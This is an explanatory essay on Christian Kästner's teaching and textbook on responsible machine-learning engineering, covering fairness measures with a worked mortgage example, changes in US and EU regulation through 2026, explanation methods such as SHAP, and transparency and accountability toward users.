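# Christian Kästner on responsible AI engineering: fairness, transparency and accountability

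## The course, the book and the case for responsible engineering

Christian Kästner is a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, where he heads the doctoral programme in that subject. He studies how to build dependable products around machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data rather than from a programmer. He has taught a course on this since 2019, and in 2025 he published a textbook that follows it almost lecture by lecture. Much of both concerns responsible engineering, the practices by which developers try to keep a product from harming people. These cover fairness towards different groups, transparency (users know that a machine has a part in decisions about them) and accountability (somebody can correct the product, and somebody answers for the harm it does). Kästner thinks engineers should secure all three in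 the design and operation of the whole product, whether or not the law requires it.

### How the course began

Kästner's research deals mainly with software analysis and highly configurable programs. He told Paderborn University in an interview that he came to machine learning through teaching. Many students in CMU's master's programme went on to build apps that used machine learning, and he tried to persuade colleagues to offer a course for them. None did, so he and his colleague Eunsuk Kang offered one themselves. He later found research problems through teaching it.

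Kästner and Kang first taught the course in fall 2019, to 12 graduate students. In *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020), they wrote that AI courses trained students to raise a model's accuracy on a fixed dataset, but that a company with a real product must also know how to update the model, how to notice that it has got worse, and what to do when it is wrong. For the assignments they therefore built a simulated film-streaming service with 160,000 users. Student teams recommended films, the simulated users watched and rated some of them, and the teams received the ratings as new data. A team that kept recommending horror films would end up with many users who liked horror, an effect that students could not see with a fixed dataset.

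From the start, the course's aims included ethics and fairness as part of requirements work, although Kästner and Kang admitted they had struggled to find mature tools for teaching fairness and explainability (techniques for learning why a model made a prediction). The course took its present name, "Machine Learning in Production", in spring 2021, as CMU's *Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems (SE4AI)* (2020) had announced. MIT Press published Kästner's book *Machine Learning in Production* on April 8, 2025. It is also free online, and Kästner donates the royalties to the charity Evidence Action. He finished the text in late 2023, so what he wrote about regulation dates from then.

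### Models, systems and requirements

The book's subtitle is "From Models to Products", and most of Kästner's recommendations depend on the distinction between the two. A model is the component that developers train on data to make predictions. The product, or system, includes the model, the other software, the user interface, the people who operate it and the setting in which they use it. In one of Kästner's examples, a sidewalk delivery robot stopped on the ramp at a street crossing and trapped a wheelchair user in the road. A better recognition model would not by itself prevent such an accident, because a robot can recognise every pedestrian correctly and still wait in the wrong place.

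Developers use machine learning where nobody can write down exact rules for the right answer. They set a goal, train a model towards it and accept that some answers will be wrong. Kästner pointed out in the Paderborn interview that a model with 99.9 percent accuracy still errs once in a thousand cases, and that nobody can predict which one. He therefore treats the model as an unreliable part and looks for safety in the system around it. Software engineers have decades of practice in building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Much of that practice is expensive, though, and few teams outside fields such as aviation bother with it.

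The work begins with requirements engineering, which means finding out, negotiating and writing down what a system must do and for whom, before and while a team builds it. Kästner and Kang stress that this requires looking beyond the machine to the world around it, including who has a stake in the product, what they want and what the team is assuming about their behaviour. Even in the film simulator, a team that aimed for profit could get very different results from one that aimed for high ratings, including side effects it never intended. Similarly, whether a biased prediction does harm depends on who acts on it, which a developer cannot tell from the model.

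Kästner and Kang postulated in 2020 that machine learning poses few truly new problems for software engineers, but tends to push projects towards the complex end of the scale, where engineers can no longer get away with sloppy habits. This was reasonable given their long experience of software projects, and at that point they had one semester of teaching to support it.

### How the responsible-engineering part grew

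CMU's *Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2019), the web page for the course's first offering, lists two lectures on fairness and one on ethics. Explainability shared a lecture with data provenance and reproducibility, and neither transparency nor accountability had a lecture of its own. By spring 2022 transparency and accountability shared a lecture, and Kästner's slides for it, *Transparency and Accountability*, covered topics from Facebook's news feed to government policy. Those slides described accountability as an ethical aspiration, but Kästner and Kang's *Transparency and Accountability* (2023) defined it as a relationship in which somebody can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Kästner and Kang also expanded the advice that organisations consider restricting how others may use their software, adding that they should consider whether to build it at all.

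*Machine Learning in Production / AI Engineering* (2026), the CMU course Kästner taught with Claire Le Goues that spring, lists separate lectures on explainability, on transparency, and on accountability and ethics. Security has two lectures, up from one. Fairness still has two, but its place in the coursework has changed. In 2019 students examined fairness alone, in an exercise on a credit-rating dataset. In 2026 it was part of the last milestone of the team project, along with security and feedback loops, so students had to consider it in a service they had built and were running themselves. This is closer to what Kästner says about systems than the 2019 exercise was.

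### The argument for acting before the law does

Kästner makes his general case in chapter 23 of the book, *Responsible Engineering*. He begins with small decisions that can have wide effects. A developer adjusts a loss function (the formula for error that training tries to minimise), changes a rule for cleaning data, or alters how results appear on a screen. Each is a local task with a clear goal and may take a few lines of code. Yet a data scientist who tunes a loss function to get more clicks on advertisements may end up promoting posts that feed depression in teenagers, and an engineer who filters fake restaurant reviews may put some minority-owned restaurants at a disadvantage. Kästner uses these hypothetical examples to show how harm can occur without anybody intending or noticing it. He also cites real failures, several of which did not involve machine learning. The Horizon accounting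 software in Britain led to the wrongful conviction of 540 postal workers, and a trading program lost Knight Capital $460 million.

Despite the reach of their work, software developers mostly carry no legal responsibility for it. The MIT License, a standard licence for giving away code, disclaims every warranty and all liability for damages, and most other licences, including commercial ones, contain similar clauses. Kästner observes that software engineering is arguably one of very few professions to have got away with this. Such clauses have protected companies and individuals from claims over bugs and security holes, and have made even negligence hard to establish. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices are more exposed because their software is part of a product for which somebody is already liable.

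Kästner separates law from ethics, so the absence of legal liability does not settle what a developer ought to do. The state enforces law with penalties. Ethics guides people in judging right and wrong but is not binding, and those who violate it usually have only public anger to fear. Kästner notes that people use "morality" as a synonym for ethics or to distinguish an individual's views from a group's. Professional ethics are the standards a profession sets for its own members. As an example from outside computing, he cites Martin Shkreli, the head of a drug company, who bought the rights to a 60-year-old medicine and raised its price from $13 to $750 a pill. This was legal, but the public widely condemned it.

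Doctors and lawyers have well-codified professional standards. Software engineers have codes such as that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose members are expected to avoid harm and strive for high quality. The ACM code has few means of enforcement, and any penalties a professional body imposes usually matter only within that body. That leaves the individual's wish to be a good person, or to look like one. Kästner adds that high standards can help an organisation's reputation and help it keep staff, and says he hopes his readers care.

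Kästner expected more regulation. In his account, the United States tends to regulate after disasters and Europe before them. Agencies may find new uses for old statutes. In April 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission announced that it reads a 1914 ban on unfair and deceptive practices as covering the sale of racially biased algorithms. Ignoring industry standards might in time count as negligence. But existing rules cover narrow aspects of software, often in a single industry or country, and people are harmed in the meantime. He therefore argued that engineers should learn about the likely problems and known remedies now, "regulation or not".

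### Self-regulation, ethics washing and ethics bashing

Large technology companies also say they are not waiting for the law. They publish principles, set up ethics councils and pay for research. According to Kästner, they argue that they have more expertise than officials and can move faster than bureaucrats who write stifling rules. He comments that nobody outside a company can enforce its promises, and that the company chooses both the goals and how far to pursue them.

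Some critics he reports go further and accuse the companies of "ethics washing", or putting up an acceptable front to avoid government regulation while paying little attention to practices that work, especially those that get in the way of business. In their slides, Kästner and Kang quote the writer Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in *The Intercept* in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. In 2023 they also recommended, as optional reading, Jacob Metcalf and Emanuel Moss's essay "Owning Ethics", on corporate logics and how ethics became an institution in Silicon Valley. Other critics distrust even the companies that ask for regulation, suspecting that they want rules that match what they already do and that small competitors cannot afford to follow, a problem known as regulatory capture.

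"Ethics bashing" is the opposite reaction. Some people have seen ethics used as marketing and dismiss the whole discussion as a cover for bad conduct or an academic exercise. Kästner disagrees. He says hard questions remain, such as which notion of fairness suits a given product, but developers can already do a good deal to reduce risk. They can look for ways a system might hurt people (hazard analysis) or an attacker might abuse it (threat modelling), use explanations to examine a model, and require human supervision.

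This is a good answer to the bashers, but it does less to meet the charge of ethics washing. A team may sincerely analyse hazards and its employer may ship the product anyway, and a voluntary practice has the same weakness that Kästner finds in corporate self-regulation. He does not offer the practice as a substitute for law, and his advice to organisations includes "follow the law". He also advises them to have written policies that define who is responsible for what, and his research group later tested whether such documents change what developers do.

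### Present harms and catastrophic ones

Kästner gives one sentence in chapter 23 to the fear that AI might end humanity. He writes that science fiction and "some researchers" warn of a robot uprising, but that we should worry about safety even without such scenarios because ordinary systems already do harm. His examples are smart-home devices that shut off the heating in freezing weather and autonomous cars that crash. He neither accepts nor rebuts the researchers' arguments. According to him, critics of ethics washing complain that companies point to distant dangers and ignore present ones, and these critics cite the open letter of early 2023 that called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful language models.

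The 2023 slides are closer to the critics' position. Kästner and Kang reproduce posts by Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan opposing the letter, and on a slide titled "Wishful Worries" they write that "we are distracted" by the fairness and safety of hypothetical systems when most systems fail because they never worked. The slide cites a 2022 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of this is Kästner's own view and how much summarizes theirs.

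A US government reluctant to regulate has since begun to take the larger dangers more seriously. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech* that a June 2026 executive order asks AI companies to give US officials up to 30 days to assess the most capable models before release. Everyday failures also need attention, but the risk of irreparable damage has to be assessed before a model is released.

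### What became of the rules of 2023

When Kästner finished the book, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. He described it as the closest thing to serious regulation and expected it to become law in 2024 and take effect about two years later. It did become law that year. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its first bans have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and its transparency rules since August 2, 2026. The draft that Kästner summarised classed foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) as high-risk, but the final act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

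The AI Act's high-risk rules, the ones closest to Kästner's programme, require continuing risk assessment, documentation, monitoring and human oversight in fields such as hiring and education. The member states gave final approval to a delay on June 29, 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards did not exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Kästner wrote in 2023 that it remained to be seen which practices and what evidence would show compliance, and this is still unsettled for most of the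 high-risk rules.

Kästner called President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 a significant step, while noting that it mostly told agencies to study, advise and report. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and formally reported the revocation to Congress in a letter that March, published as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The testing arrangement that followed the June 2026 order is voluntary, and in September the government had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Later that month, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

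Kästner put his forecast under the heading "Regulation is Coming". Developers who read it as a reason to prepare early have less cause to hurry than they did in 2023. The delay strengthens his other reason, that people are harmed while the rules are pending. Job applicants already deal with hiring software, but European companies that sell it have another year before the high-risk rules apply to them.

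## Fairness as a requirement of the whole product

*Fairness*, Kästner's book chapter on wrongful discrimination, uses the running example of a bank that automates mortgage decisions by training a model on past applications to predict who will repay. Automation could remove some of the prejudice of individual loan officers, but the data reflects American banks' history of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. Kästner notes that in 2019 white families in the US held on average 7.8 times as much wealth as Black families. A model could therefore judge every applicant accurately and still turn down far more Black applicants than white ones. Whether that is unfair depends on the bank's definition of fairness, which Kästner thinks the bank has to choose before it measures anything.

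### Equality, equity and three measures

Kästner says people tend to hold one of two views of fairness when groups start from unequal positions. Under equality, a bank applies one standard to everybody with the same risk and accepts that the groups may end up with different shares of the loans. Under equity, it tries to bring those shares closer together, if necessary by taking more risk on applicants from a disadvantaged group. He also mentions justice, which would remove the imbalance itself, for instance by making housing a public right so that nobody needs a mortgage, but a product team can't make that kind of change.

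Kästner explains three of the many measures researchers have proposed for a model's fairness. Each refers to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which a decision should not wrongfully depend. In the formulas below, A is that attribute, with the values 0 and 1 for two groups. Y is the actual outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), and Y′ is the model's prediction (1 if it supports granting the loan).

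Anti-classification requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the prediction. For a model f and every possible applicant x:

f(x[A←0]) = f(x[A←1])

Developers can satisfy this criterion by deleting the attribute from the data. An outsider can test it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in that attribute, and a single pair with different results proves a violation. Kästner considers the criterion weak because a model can often infer the deleted attribute from other data. An address may be a proxy for race, and "cheerleading" or "sailing team" on a form may be clues to sex and class.

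Group fairness requires that groups receive positive decisions at similar rates:

P[Y′=1 | A=1] = P[Y′=1 | A=0]

This measure corresponds to equity. It doesn't depend on whether the predictions were right, so it is easy to monitor but also easy to satisfy badly. In Kästner's example, a bank satisfies it by accepting the safest 20 percent of white applicants and a random 20 percent of Black applicants.

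Equalized odds requires that the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. A false positive is a loan to somebody who defaults, and a false negative is a refusal to somebody who would have repaid:

P[Y′=1 | Y=0, A=1] = P[Y′=1 | Y=0, A=0]

P[Y′=0 | Y=1, A=1] = P[Y′=0 | Y=1, A=0]

Kästner links equalized odds to equality. Equalized odds is harder to check than group fairness, since a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. When a decision grants a benefit, such as a loan, teams often compare only the false negative rates.

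*Building Fair Products* (2024), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides by Kästner and Sherry Wu, includes a class exercise that shows how much fairness measures can differ. A cancer prognosis model gives a positive prediction for 3.4 percent of men and 3.6 percent of women, so it meets group fairness. But its false negative rate is 64 percent for men and 13 percent for women.

### A worked example

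Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a mortgage, and that 800 in the first group and 500 in the second would repay it.

A perfect predictor accepts exactly those 800 and those 500. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it fails group fairness because it accepts 80 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.625.

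Now suppose the bank accepts the 650 best applicants from each group. The acceptance rates are equal, so group fairness holds. In the first group, the bank rejects 150 of the 800 people who would have repaid, a false negative rate of 18.75 percent, and accepts nobody who would default. In the second group, it accepts all 500 people who would repay and 150 of the 500 who would default, a false positive rate of 30 percent. Both error rates differ between the groups, so the bank violates both halves of equalized odds.

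The first model was already perfect, so a better one would not help. When groups repay at different rates, the bank can satisfy both measures only if it accepts good and bad risks at the same rate, as it would by drawing lots.

The bank could also raise the ratio from 0.625 to 0.8 by cutting the first group's loans to 625 and leaving the second group's at 500. It would then refuse 175 people who would have repaid, and nobody in the second group would gain. A loan also doesn't always benefit the person who gets it, since the 150 who default may lose their homes. A team that tracked only the acceptance ratio would miss both problems.

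### The four-fifths rule and US enforcement since 2023

A ratio of 0.8 is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging how employers select staff. The selection rate of the disadvantaged group should be at least 80 percent of the other group's:

P[Y′=1 | A=1] / P[Y′=1 | A=0] ≥ 0.8

(The book prints this with "< 0.8", which describes a violation; the 2024 slides print it correctly.) An employer below the threshold has not necessarily broken the law, but must show a business need for the way it selects people. If the same test applied to the invented bank, its perfect predictor would fail, and the bank would reply that it had lent to everyone who would repay.

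The rule is used in disparate-impact law, under which a practice that looks neutral can be illegal because of its effects. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later wrote it into employment law, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Disparate treatment, by contrast, means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Kästner wrote in 2023 that courts had focused more on disparate impact in recent decades. He also quoted a warning from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it could challenge lenders whose use of postcodes hurt particular ethnic groups.

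Federal agencies have since largely abandoned the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. That August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises banks, deleted disparate impact from its examination manual, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed the doctrine from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

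In August 2026 the FTC followed with the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The agency will bring no more disparate-impact cases and no longer reads its general ban on unfair practices as covering discrimination. This withdraws the position on biased algorithms that Kästner had cited as a sign of coming regulation. A footnote in the statement lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies".

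The rule is also under challenge in employment law. Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice "Declares" EEOC's Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that, in an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law and, according to the National Law Review, projected final action in November 2026 in its agenda.

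The FTC argues that a company can reliably protect itself against statistical claims only by balancing its outcomes by race, which is itself discrimination. The worked example partly supports this, because the bank could equalise its acceptance rates only by holding the two groups to different standards. The FTC adds that courts are experienced at finding a hidden motive behind a neutral rule. That answer is weaker for machine learning, because a model can pick up an address as a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

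The underlying statutes have not changed. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still bring private disparate-impact suits. On October 29, two organisations sued over the new credit regulation, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Deliberate discrimination in lending remains illegal, and the FTC says it will continue to pursue it.

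This also affects one of Kästner's technical remedies, in which a bank achieves group fairness by setting a separate risk threshold for each group. He likens this to affirmative action, but he also says that using an applicant's sex to decide on a mortgage breaks US law, and he does not reconcile the two. Lenders could lawfully help disadvantaged groups in a narrow way, through special purpose credit programs. The new regulation bans some of these programs, and on August 25, 2026, seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged them (NCUA, 2026). An American lender that prefers equity now has fewer legal ways to pursue it than when Kästner wrote.

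### Why the choice is political

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a tool used by judges in several US states to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS violated equalized odds, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was fair because its false discovery rates were similar, meaning that the chance of a high-risk label being wrong did not depend on race.

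Both could be right, because they divided the same mistakes by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of mistaken labels among all the people who do not reoffend. The false discovery rate is their share among all the people labelled high-risk. The 2024 slides cite a result by Chouldechova: if the false discovery rates are equal but the groups reoffend at different rates, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. (A perfect predictor would escape this, but nobody has one for crime.)

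As a rule of thumb, the slides suggest comparing false positive rates for punishments, since the harm lies in an undeserved penalty, and false negative rates for help such as loans or food subsidies. This rule would favour ProPublica, but Northpointe maintained that its own measure was better for punitive decisions. We can work out mathematically which measures conflict, but choosing between them requires a judgment about whose mistakes matter most. Kästner therefore calls the choice "inherently political" and asks the team to justify it.

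He gives a milder case from a study by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues. A company had tried to show a wider range of people in image searches for terms such as "CEO", and some users thought this was unethical manipulation of the results. An earlier version of the course slides, *Building Fair Products*, treats such conflicts like any other negotiation over requirements. Someone, often the project owner, has to decide, and the team should document the decision and the reasons for it. The project owner has as much power as before, but people who can see the document can challenge the choice more easily.

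### What a team should ask first

Kästner starts with requirements engineering, asking first what the system is for, what benefits it brings and who gets them. The team then asks which groups, including small minorities, will use the product or be affected by it, and how wrongful discrimination could hurt them. A system can withhold something from people, such as a loan, a job interview or a service that works properly. It can also demean them or reinforce a stereotype, as when a language model treats doctors as male by default. The team also needs to know whether the software will act on a prediction or only show it to an employee.

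Next the team chooses the protected attributes. Anti-discrimination law provides a first list, but Kästner advises looking further. Body height may matter in a system that detects pedestrians, hair style in one that screens job applications, and social class in college admissions. The team also asks what the people concerned consider fair, where they disagree, how the training data was collected, and whether fairness will lower accuracy, reduce profit or take extra time. But better data on a badly served group can improve the whole model, and a fairer product may attract more customers.

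Developers cannot answer all this from their own experience. Kästner gives the example of an autistic customer who might find the figurative language in a mortgage form hard to understand. Measuring the model's predictions would not reveal this problem. He recommends showing mock-ups to the people affected. If the team cannot reach them, it can invent a representative user and ask what that person would do, but this is a poor substitute because the team will bring its own blind spots to the character.

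### Remedies outside the model

Because the model is only one part of the system, a team can sometimes prevent harm without changing the model. In one of Kästner's examples, the developers of a photo-captioning product had trouble with gender bias in the words "doctor" and "nurse". The distinction did not matter much to the product, so they replaced both words with "healthcare worker". In another, a photo-sharing service whose model had, in rare cases, labelled people as apes stopped showing any results for apes. That made the service worse for animal photographs but protected its main use, sharing pictures of friends and family.

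Other designs limit the damage from a wrong prediction. When one online tutoring system detects possible cheating, it gives the student another exercise instead of an accusation, so a student flagged by mistake loses little. A bank could wait to report a refusal to anyone else until an employee has checked it.

Human review is the most obvious remedy, but it may be the least dependable. Kästner suggests that the bank manually review applications from first-time buyers, people with lower incomes or people in unusual jobs if the model is less accurate for them. But reviewers need time and information, and they may be biased too. He cites Nick Lally's study of predictive policing, in which officers tended to use the predictions that matched their own views and ignore the rest. Even a fair model can do harm in such a department by making the officers' prejudices seem objective.

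Kästner expects more from better data collection, since most sources of bias are found at that stage. Students usually receive a fixed dataset, but the 2024 slides cite a survey by Holstein and colleagues in which 65 percent of practitioners had some control over collecting or curating their data. A bank, for example, can decide whether its form asks about unconventional income, and it can gather more records on groups it knows little about.

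It also has to watch for feedback loops. If the bank retrains its model on its own past decisions, earlier refusals become evidence for new ones. Kästner suggests discarding automatically declined applications from the training data and keeping those that a person reviewed. This breaks the loop only to the extent that the reviewers judge independently of the model. The slides also cite a 2020 simulation study to warn that a model that meets a fairness criterion at first can still do harm over time. Teams therefore have to keep measuring after release.

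### When a fair version is not enough

The sharpest objection to fairness checks is that a monstrous system can pass them. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made it in a 2019 paper, "A Mulching Proposal", about an algorithmic system for turning elderly people into nutrient slurry. The system would satisfy group fairness if it selected victims of every race and sex at the same rate, and developers could improve its fairness score without making it any more acceptable. Kang's lecture slides *Fairness: Beyond Model* and the earlier version of *Building Fair Products* listed the paper as required reading. By fall 2024, Holstein and colleagues' study of practitioners had replaced it.

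Kästner says a team must be willing to abandon the project. In his chapter he calls this willingness a strong sign that an organisation takes fairness seriously, and the slides list "Do not build the system in the first place" among the ways to deal with a feedback loop. Kang places the decision early, when the team defines its task, and credits the advice to a 2019 tutorial by Holstein and others.

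This answers the objection in principle. A team asks what a system is for before measuring anything, and would reject the slurry machine at that point. Real cases are less obvious, though, and the people who can cancel a product often stand to profit from it. Whether a team can abandon a product depends on how its employer organises the work.

### Making fairness part of the job

When he finished the book, Kästner found that most teams did no fairness work, even where members acknowledged a problem in interviews. He lists the obstacles, drawing mainly on interview studies by Holstein and colleagues and by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues. Organisations usually act only in response to the press, regulators or activists. Small companies find the subject vague and too complicated for their resources. Volunteers do much of the work outside their official duties, get no credit for it at promotion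 time and may be seen as troublemakers. Nobody can easily show that the work raised sales or prevented a scandal. Privacy rules may keep developers from seeing the attributes they need in order to check for bias, and lessons from one project often do not carry over to the next.

His remedy is to make fairness work a formal part of development, with a named person responsible for each piece. He proposes five deliverables:

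1. Requirements documents include mandatory sections on discrimination risks, protected attributes and fairness goals.
2. Fairness measurements run in continuous integration, the automated tests that developers trigger whenever they change the software.
3. Insiders or outsiders audit the product before each release.
4. The team sets fairness targets for the product in use and monitors whether it meets them.
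5. Managers include long-term fairness among the key performance indicators by which they judge the product's success.

These measures directly address several of the obstacles. A person with an assigned task can get credit for it, and it is easier to notice that a document is missing than that good intentions are. The measures help less with privacy rules, since a bank that does not know its applicants' race cannot compare acceptance rates by race. Kästner also expects developers to complain about bureaucracy, and recommends keeping the work light and explaining its purpose. His case for the five deliverables rests mostly on what practitioners said they lacked and hoped for, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of teams that use the deliverables with teams that don't.

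None of this works without support from management. Some advocates told researchers they had won it by presenting fairness as a way to avoid expensive rework, by showing measured benefits, by campaigning persistently inside their organizations, or through pressure from customers and regulators. Pressure from federal regulators in the United States is now much weaker.

Kästner would give everybody enough training to recognise a fairness problem and know when to ask for help, without trying to make every developer an expert. Specialists would advise the teams and carry out or guide the audits. A company that cannot afford a dedicated group might give the job to its legal department. Whoever does this job needs the authority to demand evidence that a team has done the fairness work, because without it they are in the same position as the volunteers.

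Specialists and developers also need a written record, because the people who collect data, train a model and build the product around it often work in separate teams. Kästner recommends model cards and datasheets. A model card describes a model's intended uses, its accuracy for different groups and its limitations. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, whom it represents and its known biases. He cites an experiment by Karen Boyd as encouraging evidence that a datasheet can prompt engineers to think about ethical problems in their data. In the mortgage case, a new developer could learn from a datasheet that the "bad risks" in the training data include people the bank refused, who never had the chance to repay.

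## What users are told, how they can appeal and who is accountable

Model cards and datasheets inform colleagues, but a customer whom a bank turns down sees neither and may not know that a model was involved in the decision. In the slides for *Transparency and Accountability*, Kästner and Kang therefore distinguish explainability, which mostly helps developers find faults in a model, from transparency, which lets users know that an algorithm exists and roughly how it works.

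### How an explanation is calculated

In *Explainability*, a chapter of his book, Kästner describes several ways to explain a single prediction. The most common, SHAP, uses the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players in a game. SHAP treats each fact about an applicant as a player and the prediction as the gain. It replaces some of the applicant's values with other people's, runs the model again, and repeats this many times to calculate how far each fact moves the prediction.

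Suppose a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10 percent, and one applicant's at 45 percent because of low savings and a short job history. With only the savings to go on, the model would predict 20 percent, and with only the job history 15 percent. The savings add 10 points if SHAP considers them first and 30 points if it considers them second. Each fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders:

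Savings: ½(20 − 10) + ½(45 − 15) = 20 points

Job history: ½(15 − 10) + ½(45 − 20) = 15 points

The two values add up to 35 points, exactly the gap between this applicant and the average one. With 20 facts there would be over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values.

This explanation is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't show that low savings and a short job history together raise the risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects. An applicant who read "savings: 20 points" might expect ordinary savings to lower the risk by 20 points, but it would fall by about 30. The applicant also can't tell from these values whether the model should take savings into account.

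The same prediction can have several equally correct explanations. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to produce the result. In Kästner's example, a model predicts a new arrest for anybody under 40 with five or more prior arrests, whatever else is true of them. A counterfactual is a change that would have reversed the result. *Explainability and Interpretability*, Carnegie Mellon University's slides for the matching lecture, gives the example of a rejected applicant who would have got the loan with more than $100 in savings. Somebody has to choose which explanation to show, and a company can choose the one that makes it look best.

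Many explanations are also only approximations of what the model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models simple enough to read. Researchers have built a scorecard that uses a person's age and arrest record to predict reoffending about as accurately as commercial tools such as COMPAS, and a judge can see the whole scorecard at once. Kästner agrees that such models are better for sentencing and bail, but notes that for many other problems people expect them to be less accurate, or at least harder to build.

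### Knowing that a model exists

Kästner opens the book's chapter 29, *Transparency and Accountability*, with a 2015 study in which Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed Facebook users about their news feeds. Sixty-two percent did not know that an algorithm selected the posts they saw. Many had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and assumed the friend had hidden the posts from them on purpose. They were surprised and angry to learn about the algorithm. But when the researchers followed up, the users were as satisfied with Facebook as before, used it more actively and felt more in control.

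The 62 percent figure describes only the Facebook users interviewed. The follow-up still weakens one reason for hiding a model, the fear that people will leave once they know about it. The feeling of control is less reassuring, because settings that did nothing could give people the same feeling in a 2018 experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, which the slides cite.

In hiring, a hidden model can also mislead the employer. Kästner mentions managers who discovered that screening software in their company had been discarding applicants before anyone saw them. Until then, the managers could not have objected to the filter. Kästner suggests simple remedies, such as a label reading "we think you'll like" above a selection, or a button that shows what the software has filtered out.

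### Mental models and misplaced trust

People who know about a model form a theory of how it works, whether or not anyone explains it to them. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* reports ten such "folk theories" about the news feed, some of them unexpected, from interviews with 40 Facebook users. A wrong theory does more damage in a courtroom, and Kästner gives the hypothetical example of judges who believe that a risk tool compares the defendant with the most similar past case. Designers can correct such ideas by listing the factors the tool uses and showing how close the defendant is to a different score.

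A roughly correct mental model also helps people decide how far to trust a system. Kästner describes trust as the belief that a system has the user's interests in mind, and a willingness to accept the risk of its mistakes. People who trust a system don't have to check every result, but they need to know when to check. They can learn this from experience, or from information about how developers built and tested the system.

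Explanations can make people less careful. The slides cite work by Simone Stumpf, Adrian Bussone and Dympna O'Sullivan, which found that people question a model less when it comes with an explanation, even an unreliable or incomprehensible one. In another example, both experts and laypeople put too much trust in numerical explanations they could not interpret. A bank employee who reviews refusals might therefore catch fewer mistakes when shown the model's reasons. This complicates Kästner's aim of using explanations to support human oversight, and he warns that companies could exploit the effect.

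### Whether explanations invite cheating

Companies also worry that people will exploit the rules once they know them. An applicant who learns that $100 in savings would have secured a loan can borrow the money for a day and apply again. According to Kästner, a model can be gamed this way when it relies on weak proxies. People with some savings may default less often, but borrowing $100 for a day does not make an applicant more likely to repay a loan.

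If the model relies on causes, an explanation can encourage good conduct. A student who knows that an automatic grader rewards the actual work rather than superficial features of the answer has to do the work to get the grade. Kästner would therefore replace proxies with causes wherever possible. For some products, such as spam filters and face recognition, this often isn't possible, and a detailed explanation would mainly help attackers. Secrecy gives these products only limited protection, because outsiders can learn a lot by submitting inputs and watching the results.

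A feature can be hard to fake and also outside a person's control. The slides illustrate resistance to gaming with a short list of rules, one of which predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20. A defendant can't fake or change his age or sex, so knowing the rule gives him no reason to behave differently.

### What an explanation is for

Kästner asks teams to decide what an explanation is for before designing it. The aim might be to help people judge when to rely on the model, give them grounds for an appeal, or show them respect. Teams then have to test the explanation on users, for instance by measuring whether they overturn the decisions they should. High-stakes decisions such as loans and hiring call for more explanation than spelling corrections or music recommendations. The book mostly leaves out how to design explanations for users, though Kästner's research group later tested how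 well developers write them.

A study of a cancer tool shows that people may want to know much more than the reason for one prediction. Kästner calls the participants radiologists, but *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 21 pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples. The researchers spoke to them before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The doctors asked how the tool compared with human experts, which cases it found difficult and what data its developers had trained it on. They also wondered whether it had information they lacked and whether it graded cancers more severely than their colleagues did. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

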